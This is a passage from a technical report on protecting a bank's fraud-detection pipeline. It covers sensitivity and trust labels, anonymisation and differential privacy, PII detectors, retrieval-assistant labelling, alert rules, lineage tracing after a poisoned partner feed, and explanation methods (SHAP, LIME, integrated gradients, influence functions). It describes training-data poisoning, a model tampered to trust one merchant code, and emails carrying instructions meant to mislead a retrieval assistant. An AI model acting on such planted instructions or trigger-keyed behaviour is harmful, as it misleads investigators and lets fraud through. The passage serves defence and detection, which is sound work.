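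The rule also pushes labels in one direction. Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's tables are Confidential and an analyst joins ten of them at random. The probability that the result is Confidential is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent, and with twenty tables it is 64 per cent. Real joins aren't random, and customer tables turn up in many of them, so the true figures are probably higher. After a few rounds nearly everything is Confidential and Low, and staff get blanket access because they couldn't work otherwise. The pipeline then treats all data equally, which standards bodies advise against, according to AWS's *Data classification overview*.

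Labelling columns instead of whole tables slows this down. If an analyst takes only the reputation score from the joined training table, the extract can remain Public. The pipeline's lineage has to record which input columns went into each output column.

The labels need protection too, because an attacker who can change a label from Low to High doesn't have to alter the data. A bank can keep labels in a central catalogue or bind them to the data by signing the label and the file's hash together. A catalogue makes labels easy to change but doesn't track copies that people make elsewhere. A signed label can travel with each copy, but the bank has to find and re-sign every copy when the level changes. Using both methods takes more work but covers more cases.

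### Lowering a level

Anyone should be able to raise a sensitivity label or lower a trust label. The opposite changes need approval from someone other than the person who wants the data.

Anonymisation is the usual reason for lowering the sensitivity label on data. *Personal data management in AI systems in practice* describes several methods. Suppression removes a field, such as the customer's name. Generalisation replaces an exact value with a range, so that a salary of €45,000 becomes €40,000–€50,000. Perturbation adds random noise or swaps values between records.

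Removing names rarely makes data anonymous. One of the text's exercises uses a census dataset of 1,000 people with no names, dates of birth, social security numbers or postcodes, yet race and country together still single out one person. Card payments contain far more detail, and a few known purchases might single out a customer.

A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their combination of identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If k is 20, an outsider who knows someone's age band and district can narrow the search to no fewer than 20 records. But if all 20 people were victims of fraud, the outsider learns that this person was a victim without knowing which record is theirs.

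Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A randomised procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any result can become because a particular person is in the data. The privacy budget, ε, sets that limit. The probabilities with and without that person differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. A "differentially private" label that doesn't state ε is therefore no reason to lower a classification.

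Suppose the bank wants to publish how many customers disputed a payment at each merchant, and each customer counts at most once per merchant. For a single merchant's count, it can achieve ε = 0.5 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2, which moves the count up or down by 2 on average. That hardly matters for a chain where 3,000 customers disputed payments, but it makes the figure almost useless for a corner shop where three did. A customer who disputes payments at several merchants affects several counts, and each one uses up more of the budget.

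The agencies point out that protecting a model against membership inference reduces its accuracy somewhat. The loss may be large for a fraud model, because fraud is rare and the noise added in training hides rare patterns first. Weekly retraining also weakens the differential privacy guarantee. If a customer's records stay in the data for fifty releases at ε = 0.5 each, simple addition gives a total of 25, which allows the probability of a given set of releases to change by a factor of about 72 billion depending on whether those records are included. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the bank has to do it for the whole year's releases rather than for a single model.

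I would lower the classification of aggregate statistics fairly readily. I would lower it for masked records only after someone has tried to re-identify people in them, and almost never for the fraud model's weights.

Even a perfect privacy guarantee for customers wouldn't stop a thief from using stolen weights to test disguised payments. The approval should record the method, its settings and an expiry date, since new datasets may make re-identification easier.

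None of these methods makes data more trustworthy. For example, adding noise to a poisoned record leaves it poisoned. Raising a trust label requires evidence about the data's origin or accuracy, such as confirmation from a second source.

### Automatic labelling and its errors

A large bank has too many tables to label by hand, so it will use software to label many of them. The simplest tools search for keywords. Others look for patterns, such as the format of a card number, or use a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples. Newhouse and colleagues consider machine learning the most capable approach but complex to set up and manage. A tool can also classify a file by its location, which works if the bank controls what people store there, but not for a shared folder.

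Even a good tool produces many false alarms when sensitive data is uncommon. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tables are sensitive, and a tool finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 4 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sensitive tables | 450 | 50 |
| 9,500 other tables | 380 | 9,120 |

The tool flags 830 tables, and 450 of those flags (54 per cent) are correct. If only 50 of the 10,000 tables were sensitive, about one in ten of the same tool's flags would be correct.

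Staff could check all 830 flags in about 70 hours, at five minutes each, and remove the 380 false ones. This would not find the 50 tables that the tool missed, which are among the 9,170 unflagged ones. A random check of 300 unflagged tables would find one or two of them on average. The misses are also more dangerous than the false flags, because the pipeline will give those tables its weakest protection.

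Measured results for detecting personal data in text are mostly worse than the 90 per cent in this example. The multilingual benchmark *REDACT* (2026) compared five detectors. Its overall score gives credit for finding part of a passage. Recall here is the share of the most sensitive items that the detector found.

| Detector | Overall score | Recall on most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |
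| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |

Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, relies heavily on patterns. It found 23 per cent of the least sensitive items but only 7 per cent of the most sensitive, perhaps because phone numbers have a standard format, unlike a person's religion. The Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 also overstates its general performance, since much of it came from account and identity numbers, and the tool performed poorly on categories such as religion.

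These figures count individual mentions, while a bank labels whole documents and needs only one correct hit in each. If a document has three highly sensitive mentions and a detector finds each with a probability of 0.77, it will find at least one 99 per cent of the time. That assumes independent errors, but a detector that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it again. Newer language models may do better, but a bank that sends Confidential text to an outside company's model for labelling has already disclosed it, so it should run the detector on its own systems or have a contract that covers this use.

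False flags often come from a lack of context. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Presidio and Google's Cloud DLP treat any match with a known personal-data pattern as sensitive, without checking the rest of the table. In the merchant feed, a shop's public phone number would look the same as a customer's private one. Microsoft's recommended remedies include exact data matching, in which the bank compares values with its own customer list and flags the shop's number only if it also belongs to a customer.

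Vendors' demonstrations don't show how well a tool will work. In the 2026 NIST project, Newhouse and colleagues ran four commercial tools on the same 25,884 synthetic files. One tool marked 12,431 of the files as highly private and 10,363 as containing highly sensitive health information. The team had made the files and knew their contents, but checking for labelling errors was outside the project's scope, and the draft gives no error rates.

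A bank can borrow the idea to make the missing measurement of recall. It could plant several hundred invented customer records in ordinary folders and count how many the tool finds. Testing a random sample of real tables is also useful, but it measures recall imprecisely. Only about 20 of 400 tables would be sensitive, and if the tool found 18 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

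All these tools label data by sensitivity. Software can't judge from the content whether data is trustworthy in the same way, because a competent fake review looks like a real one. The trust label has to be based on how the data arrived, which is another reason to attach it at ingestion.

### Free text and retrieval systems

A database column has a name and a fixed type, so one label can cover a million values. Free text lacks that structure, and a single document can mix very different kinds of information. For example, an investigator's note on a disputed payment might contain a card number, a rumour about a merchant and a paragraph copied from the bank's public website. Newhouse and colleagues call such unstructured data the greatest challenge for classification. They also mention the difficulty of portion marking, or giving different parts of a document different labels.

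Suppose the bank builds an assistant that answers investigators' questions from old case notes. Such a system splits each document into passages, computes an embedding for each passage and stores both in an index. When someone asks a question, the system finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

A document can lose its label before it is split into passages. One product in the NIST demonstration stores its labels in the properties of Office files. A program that extracts only the text drops those labels, so Confidential passages enter the index unlabeled. The indexing job should copy both labels onto every passage, along with the document's identity and version, and reject documents that have no labels.

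Giving every passage the document's label is safe but restricts more text than necessary. If a 40-page case file has one card number on page 12, all 40 pages become Confidential. Labelling each passage separately avoids this but depends on the detector, which has fewer chances to find something in each passage. Investigators also abbreviate, for instance by writing only a card's last digits. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 2 per cent of partial mentions and 7 per cent of disguised ones. I think the bank should accept the over-classification for case notes.

 

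The system should check the investigator's permissions before it searches, so that forbidden passages never reach the language model. Filtering the finished answer is riskier, because the model can paraphrase a secret in words the filter doesn't recognise. The answer takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among the passages the model received, including any it doesn't appear to have used.

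Trust labels matter here even though nobody is training a model, because a merchant's email in a case file may contain false claims or instructions written to mislead the assistant. If a passage from the email keeps its Low trust label, the system can show the investigator that the answer depends on it, or leave it out when the question requires reliable evidence.

Labels in an index also go out of date. If an owner raises a document from Internal to Confidential, its indexed passages keep the old label until someone updates them. The text and embeddings of a deleted document can also remain in the index. Recording the document's identity and version on each passage lets the bank find outdated passages and relabel or remove them.

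## Detecting tampering and misuse with data labels

Data labels help detect tampering and misuse only when a rule compares them with an event, such as a person opening a file or a training job reading it. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, a tutorial on Microsoft's AI assistant, Bertram (2026) warns that companies easily overlook this. They label a library Highly Confidential and assume the assistant can't read it, although no rule for the assistant uses the label.

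The fraud pipeline already stops its own jobs when labels and permissions don't match. Alerts cover the other cases, such as a data scientist querying a table directly or a check failing unnoticed.

### Four alert rules

The bank could start with these four rules:

| Event | What the log must contain | Alert when | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads data above their clearance | Account, dataset version, label and clearance at that moment, whether the read succeeded | A read succeeds although the label is above the clearance | The reader changed jobs and the clearance list is out of date |
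| Sensitive data reaches a lower-level store or model | Job, labels of all inputs, destination and its level, any approval to lower the label | The highest input label is above the destination's level and the log shows no approval | An approved summary, such as monthly dispute totals, whose approval is in an email |
| Low-trust data enters a high-trust training set | Training run, source and trust label of each batch, number of records, lowest trust level allowed in each column | A batch is below the level allowed in its column | Vetted data that still has its old label |
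| A label changes without explanation | Dataset hash, old and new labels, who made the change and when, approver, reason | Sensitivity falls or trust rises without a second person's approval | A scheduled review changes many labels at once |

The clearance rule should almost never fire, because access controls should refuse the read first. If it fires, the controls have failed or somebody has found a way around them, and the bank should investigate the same day. Refused reads are much more common and mostly come from people who clicked on the wrong table, so the bank could send an alert only when one account collects, say, twenty in an hour.

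The log has to store the label as it was at the time of the read. Suppose the bank reclassifies a table from Internal to Confidential in June. If an investigator looks up the current label in July, everyone who properly read the table in May will seem to have broken the rule.

The rule about lower-level stores can catch leaks that a content scanner misses. For example, a marketing analyst might train a model on the transaction table and save the model in a store meant for Internal data. The model file contains no readable card numbers, so a scanner finds nothing. But the lineage shows that the model inherited a Confidential label, so the rule fires.

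The training rule has to check each column separately because the fraud model deliberately uses Low data in its reputation scores. A rule for the whole training table would fire every week until somebody switched it off. Checking by column allows Low data in the reputation scores but still raises an alert if web data turns up among the payment amounts.

The rule about label changes protects the other three. An insider who relabels a batch of scraped reviews from Low to High can train on it without triggering the training rule. The NSA and its partners list maliciously altered metadata, the descriptive information attached to data, as a risk to AI systems, and advise organisations to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training. A missing label should also trigger an alert, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the rules by deleting labels. To limit false alarms, the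 bank can group changes by job. A review of 3,000 tables then produces one alert, and a person checks a sample.

### An insider changes the source mix

In OpenSSF's example, an insider raises the less carefully curated of two sources from 50 to 70 per cent of the training data, without altering any records. Anyone who had planted bad records in that source would now get 40 per cent more of them into training, because it supplies 7,000 of every 10,000 records instead of 5,000.

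Counting the records exposes the change. If the pipeline draws 10,000 records at random, with an equal chance of drawing from each source, the average number from each is 5,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that average, is

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50

A count of 7,000 is 2,000, or 40 standard deviations, above the average, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Even a sample of 100 would probably be enough. The expected count would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Chance alone would produce 70 or more from the weaker source about once in 25,000 samples.

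The bank's training rule allows each source's share to move by up to two percentage points, which is 200 records, or four standard deviations, in a sample of 10,000. Random sampling would exceed that limit about once in 16,000 runs, or once in 300 years of weekly runs.

Most false alarms will have other causes. Suppose the pipeline uses whatever arrives instead of drawing fixed shares, and two sources normally deliver the same amount each day. If one source fails for one day in a week, the other's share for that week rises from 50 to 54 per cent (7/13), and the alert fires. The log should include each source's record count so that staff can recognise an outage quickly.

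These checks work only if each record keeps its label when the pipeline merges the sources. Without labels, a merged table of 10,000 valid records doesn't show where each one came from, so no one can count the records from each source. A source name on each record is enough for two sources, but a pipeline with sixty also needs trust labels, because each source's share changes all the time while the total share of data labeled Low should be fairly steady.

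The bank should count the records that reached training and keep the approved shares where the pipeline's engineers can't edit them. If both figures come from the configuration file, the insider can change both. Requiring a second person to review every edit to that file is simpler and would probably catch this attack first. The count is still useful because an insider could get the same result without editing the file, by deleting records from the better source.

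The NSA and its partners suggest that abrupt changes in a model's inputs or performance are more likely to come from an attack, and gradual ones from drift. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient insider could shift the mix by one percentage point a week. As with attribution drift, the bank should compare each run with the approved mix, not only with the previous week's.

### Finding every model trained on a bad source

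Suppose the partner tells the bank on 1 September that someone has been altering its merchant feed since 1 June. The bank needs to know which models learned from the altered data. If it has kept complete lineage, it can search forward from the source:

1. Find every batch that arrived from the partner since 1 June.
2. Find every table and feature that the pipeline computed from those batches.
3. Find every training run that read any of them, and the model it produced.
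4. Find every model that started from one of those models' weights or trained on their outputs, and repeat until the search finds nothing new.

The list of affected models can be long. If each weekly model trains on the latest 26 weeks of data, a single bad batch enters the training data of 26 models in a row. If each model also starts from the previous one's weights, the bad batch may influence every later model. The list can also include models outside the fraud team, such as a credit-scoring model that shares the merchant features.

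OpenSSF suggests the open-source tool GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) for this kind of search. GUAC can help identify which models need retraining after a source turns out to be malicious or the bank has to stop using data that has reached its legal retention limit. It can also help trace a bad prediction back to the dataset the model learned it from.

No tool can search for links that nobody recorded. The bank must have stored the following at the time:

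- **For each batch:** its source, arrival time, hash and labels.
- **For each processing job:** the exact versions of its inputs, outputs and code.
- **For each training run:** the dataset versions, configuration, starting weights and hash of the finished model.
- **For each release:** where the model was in use, and between which dates.

Records need exact versions because many jobs read whatever copy of a table is latest. By September, a record listing "merchant features, latest" no longer identifies the copy that the job read in June. A data scientist who exports a table to a laptop and trains a model there also breaks the chain of records between the data and the model.

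OpenSSF acknowledges that complete lineage is hard to keep when models change often, and that later training data may come partly from earlier versions of the model. The fraud model has this problem because frauds it approves can return as training examples labeled legitimate. A search that follows these links may return every model since June. The bank could then start with the models still in use and rank them by how many altered records they learned from.

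Lineage shows that a model was exposed to bad data, but not whether the data did any harm. To find out, the bank can retrain the model without the partner's altered batches and compare the two models' scores on the same payments. Some scores will differ anyway, because repeating a training run is unlikely to produce an identical model, as OpenSSF notes. The bank can measure this normal variation by training twice on the same data and comparing the scores.

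### Confidential data entered into AI assistants

Employees can disclose confidential data by uploading it to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. A rule can detect this by comparing the file's label with the highest level the bank has approved for that assistant. The log should record the user, the assistant, whether the account belongs to the company or the employee, the file's identity and label, and whether the software blocked the upload. A typical false alarm is an upload to an assistant that the bank recently approved but hasn't yet added to its list of approved assistants. Copied and pasted text usually arrives without its label, so the bank has to rely on software that recognises sensitive content, which makes mistakes.

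Permission to use an AI assistant doesn't automatically extend to every document a user might upload. In the summer of 2025, the acting director of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, allegedly uploaded documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. None of the documents was classified, but the uploads triggered internal security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, which relays a report by Politico. CISA explained that the director had been granted access that was supposed to be "short-term and limited", according to a letter from US Senator Grassley.

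Surveys suggest that such disclosures are common. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports that, in a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, 32 per cent of those who use AI at work had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. It also describes a survey of more than 433 IT professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and Jazz, a company that sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, which watches for sensitive data leaving an organisation. Respondents said that DLP software had stopped the data from leaving in only 16 per cent of reported detections, and only 29 per cent could routinely count how often staff had sent sensitive data to AI tools over 30 days.

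These figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and Jazz benefits if companies worry about leaks. They also don't include a rate per employee or per upload, and most of the surveyed professionals couldn't routinely supply the counts needed to calculate one. The bank can calculate its own rate from the upload log, though the log won't include anything staff enter on personal phones.

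### Assistants that return labelled documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. The company can set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps anything labelled Confidential out of the answers, but in early 2026 this rule failed for some emails. In a service notice of 3 February, quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

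Microsoft later confirmed the fault in a statement, which The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reproduces in full. Microsoft said that Copilot could return content from confidential emails the user had written, but that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It also said its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with the notice unless Microsoft meant that the rules still existed but the software had failed to apply them to two folders.

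The fault lasted at least two weeks. Microsoft dated it to 21 January, though The Stack found it unclear whether that was when the fault began or when customers first reported it. Microsoft began releasing a fix within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February, but by 20 February the fix had reached most but not all affected systems. According to TechInformed, public copies of the notices omit when the defect was introduced, how many customers it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

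A rule that checked only the user's clearance would have missed this, because people were asking about their own emails, which Copilot did not have permission to read. The bank should give each assistant its own clearance. For each answer, it should log the user, the assistant, and the identity and label of every document used. An alert fires when an answer draws on a document above the assistant's clearance, even if the user may read it. This check should run separately from the assistant's own filter, so that one bug is less likely to disable both.

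The bank can also test the filter with a planted document. Office365ITPros sent an email labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. The fix had already arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. A daily test with one planted email in each folder would probably have revealed the original fault within a day. Even the correct reply disclosed that an email about Project Bunny existed. Bertram warns that citations, titles and files uploaded with a prompt can still leak when a DLP rule is in place.

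Blocking by label also misses sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control to keep unlabelled files out of answers from Cowork, another of its assistants, if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. The estimated release date is January 2027.

If an assistant may use a confidential document, its output needs a label too. Kusenberg (2026) reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that, since July 2026, files Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data it used. With that label, the bank can still use its rule about lower-level stores to detect a confidential report that someone saves in a public folder. Kusenberg notes that inheritance only classifies the output, and that keeping Copilot away from the source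 still requires a DLP rule.

Faults like the one in Copilot are probably a small part of the problem. In a ShareGate survey of nearly 1,800 IT professionals, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues*, 29 per cent said an AI tool had surfaced sensitive internal data that it shouldn't have been able to reach. Often the likely cause is that a folder was open to too many people before the assistant was introduced. About two thirds of respondents said that teams learn of incidents only afterwards, through quarterly audits or users' complaints. ShareGate specialises in Microsoft 365 governance, so it has an interest in the results.

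### What labels cannot see

Labels can't reveal poisoned data from a trusted source. If an attacker breaks into the partner's systems and alters the merchant feed before the partner signs it, the data arrives on time with a valid signature and the usual Medium label, so none of the four rules fires. Careful human review may also miss the change, since the NSA and its partners warn that subtle edits can look valid to a reviewer and still affect what a model learns.

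The agencies advise relying on agreement between sources for data collected from the web. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them. Similarly, the bank could treat a shop as low-risk only if the partner's feed, the public reviews and the bank's own payment records all support that. This makes an attack on the partner alone less useful. The check is less effective against the criminal group with its own shop, because the group's purchases and fake reviews support each other.

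Labels are also little help against an authorised user who acts in bad faith. A fraud investigator who sells customers' details has clearance for the files they open and doesn't change any labels. But the bank can count how many Confidential customer files each investigator opens and compare colleagues who do similar work. Someone who usually opens 30 a day and then opens 400 will stand out, though the reason may be a large case.

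An investigator who looks up a single neighbour will not stand out. To catch that, the bank would have to compare each file an investigator opens with their assigned cases, and send an alert when there is no match. Investigators who fill in for colleagues would cause many false alarms, and an investigator could avoid the alert by opening a bogus case first.

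## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it is faithful

Poisoned data from a trusted source carries normal labels, so the bank has to look for its effect in the model. An explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model computes and doesn't merely sound plausible. If a tampered fraud model approves a payment because of its merchant code, an explanation that attributes the approval to the customer's usual spending habits would satisfy most reviewers and hide the attack.

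Four families of methods try to explain a finished model:

| Method | Question it answers about a payment | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much did each feature raise or lower the score? | The model's outputs and a set of past payments |
| LIME | Which features matter for payments similar to this one? | The model's outputs |
| Integrated gradients | How did each feature contribute as a reference payment gradually changed into this one? | Gradients, which tree-based models don't provide |
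| Influence functions | Which training records produced this score? | The weights, gradients and training data |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that give each feature a number and argues that they all rest on assumptions. Each method requires choices, such as what to compare a payment with, and the numbers depend on those choices.

### Shapley values

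SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the change in the score. SHAP adds the features in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when a given feature joins, and averages those changes. The formula for feature i is

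φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are available. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose someone uses a stolen card for a large foreign payment at the criminal group's shop. The model has three features: amount (A), country (C) and merchant code (M). A clean model ignores M. A tampered model gives a score of 0.05 whenever it sees this shop's code:

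| Available features | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A and M | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C and M | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A, C and M | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one feature and 1/3 when it has two. For the amount in the clean model, the sets are none, C, M, and C with M:

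φ_A = ⅓(0.30 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.50 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.30 − 0.10) + ⅓(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.25

For the merchant code in the tampered model, they are none, A, C, and A with C:

φ_M = ⅓(0.05 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.05 − 0.30) + ⅙(0.05 − 0.20) + ⅓(0.05 − 0.50) = −0.233

The same calculation gives the other attributions:

| Feature | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.25 | 0.117 |
| Country | 0.15 | 0.067 |
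| Merchant code | 0 | −0.233 |
| Sum before rounding | 0.40 | −0.05 |

Both sums match the change in score, which rises from 0.10 to 0.50 for the clean model and falls from 0.10 to 0.05 for the tampered one. This check catches arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't show that the method has divided the change correctly, since 0.10, 0.10 and −0.25 also add up to −0.05.

An investigator who saw the −0.233 would have good reason to ask why one shop's code lowers the risk so much. The tampered model gives 0.05 for any amount at this shop, and the 0.117 for the amount comes entirely from sets in which M is missing. That figure is easier to misread, because it seems to mean that a smaller payment would have scored lower. Sarpong and Commey call confusion between attributions and causal effects a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

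The meaning of "missing" matters most when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the available features, but common approximations fill in the missing ones from other payments as if all features were independent. In the earlier case, a model switches from relying on a merchant's age to relying on its reputation. If the two always move together, either one is enough to predict the score, so under the original definition each gets half the credit before and after the switch, and the attributions don't show the change. If the bank fills in the features independently, the credit moves from age to reputation, but the model has to score impossible merchants, such as one that opened yesterday and has twenty years of good reviews. Filling in the features independently is probably still the better choice for detecting tampering.

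Exact Shapley values require the average score for every set of features, which means eight sets for three features and over a billion for thirty. Kernel SHAP, an approximation that works on any model, uses only a sample of the sets. If it uses 1,000 sets and fills in missing features from 100 past payments, it runs the model 100,000 times per explanation. At a millisecond per run, the 10,000 payments in the bank's release check would take nearly twelve days on one machine. For models built from decision trees, TreeExplainer computes exact values much faster. Whether a weekly check is practical therefore depends largely on the type of model.

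### Local surrogate models

LIME approximates the model with a simpler formula that only has to be accurate near one input. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, LIME creates thousands of variations of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those that resemble the original. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the results, and the weights in that formula are the explanation.

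Ribeiro and colleagues showed how this can expose a bad model that passes its accuracy test. They trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". On a new collection of web pages, it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many such words, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69 per cent). Most people without machine-learning expertise who compared the two classifiers' explanations picked the second. A bank would face a similar choice if someone had poisoned its test data.

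They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, but a merchant's reputation has a legitimate place in a fraud model, so a reviewer who sees it in an explanation still has to judge whether its weight is too large.

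LIME's random variations make its explanations change from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than Kernel SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also finds SHAP more stable, and says that LIME needs more computation than versions of SHAP designed for particular kinds of model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the score changes sharply near the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. The bank should discard explanations with a poor fit.

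### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, so it can be misleading if the output has already reached a plateau. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it fully determines the output.

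Their solution is to choose a reference input x′, move in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and average the gradient along the way:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. As with SHAP, the attributions add up to the change in the output.

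The two methods can still disagree when both are applied correctly. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two risk measures. Both measures are 0 for the reference payment, and they are 1 and 3 for the actual payment. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the measure that equals 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give each measure half, because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims. Their paper offers four other sets of properties that do single out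 integrated gradients within a class of methods.

The method usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation. It suits neural networks but not the tree-based models that many banks use, because a tree's score changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The choice of reference payment also matters for security. If the reference has the same merchant code as the payment under investigation, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the code gets no attribution, however strongly it affects the score. Using several reference payments from different merchants avoids this.

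### Tracing a score to training examples

Attributions to features may show that a model relies too much on one shop's code, but not where it learned to. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would have changed if a particular record had not been in the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics because retraining the model once for each record would take too long. Removing record z changes the model's error on payment t by approximately

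(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training records. L measures the model's error, and its gradient ∇L shows how a record pulls on each weight. H, a matrix of second derivatives, captures how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place.

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, removing images one at a time and retraining a simple model. The actual changes closely matched the estimates. The theory assumes a smooth error function with a single minimum, which most neural networks don't have. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites four studies from 2020 to 2024 that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. It also says that many newer versions have to store gradients, which takes a prohibitive amount of memory and computation.

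Poisoning can also be hard to detect one record at a time. If the criminal group makes 500 similar purchases at its shop, removing one leaves 499, so no single purchase has much influence. The bank should add up the influence of all records from each merchant or source, then retrain without the most suspicious group to confirm the result. Lineage shows which records to group together.

Recent work on language models tests whether these methods find the training text that caused an output or only text that resembles it. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training document may rank highly because of another property that often occurs with the one being studied. To separate the two, its experiment splits the training text into a part that contains the studied property and a part that doesn't. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so that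 a model can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. It also describes a more general test of whether the attributions predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. If the bank and its partner disagree about whose data caused a loss, they should agree on a method before seeing any results.

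### Interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends interpretable models for important decisions, so that no separate explanation is needed. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a complex model on every input, because then it would be the model. It must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as payment records.

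Interpretable models are attractive for security because they make some tampering visible. In a points-based scorecard, the rule favouring the criminal group's shop would be a line subtracting many points for one merchant code. Slow poisoning is harder to recognise, since the weight for reputation would look like any other. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainability in computer security, also favour interpretability by design. They show in a worked example that explanations of a complex model can sometimes lead its designers to the wrong conclusion.

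Critics reply that simple models are often less accurate. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested several models on a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability, had a recall of 35.5 per cent and a precision of 27.3 per cent. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a recall of 39.5 per cent and a precision of 60.9 per cent. For every 1,000 frauds, logistic regression would catch 355 and raise about 945 false alarms, while XGBoost would catch 395 and raise about 254. The roughly 690 extra false alarms would mean more work for staff and more customers whose cards stop working.

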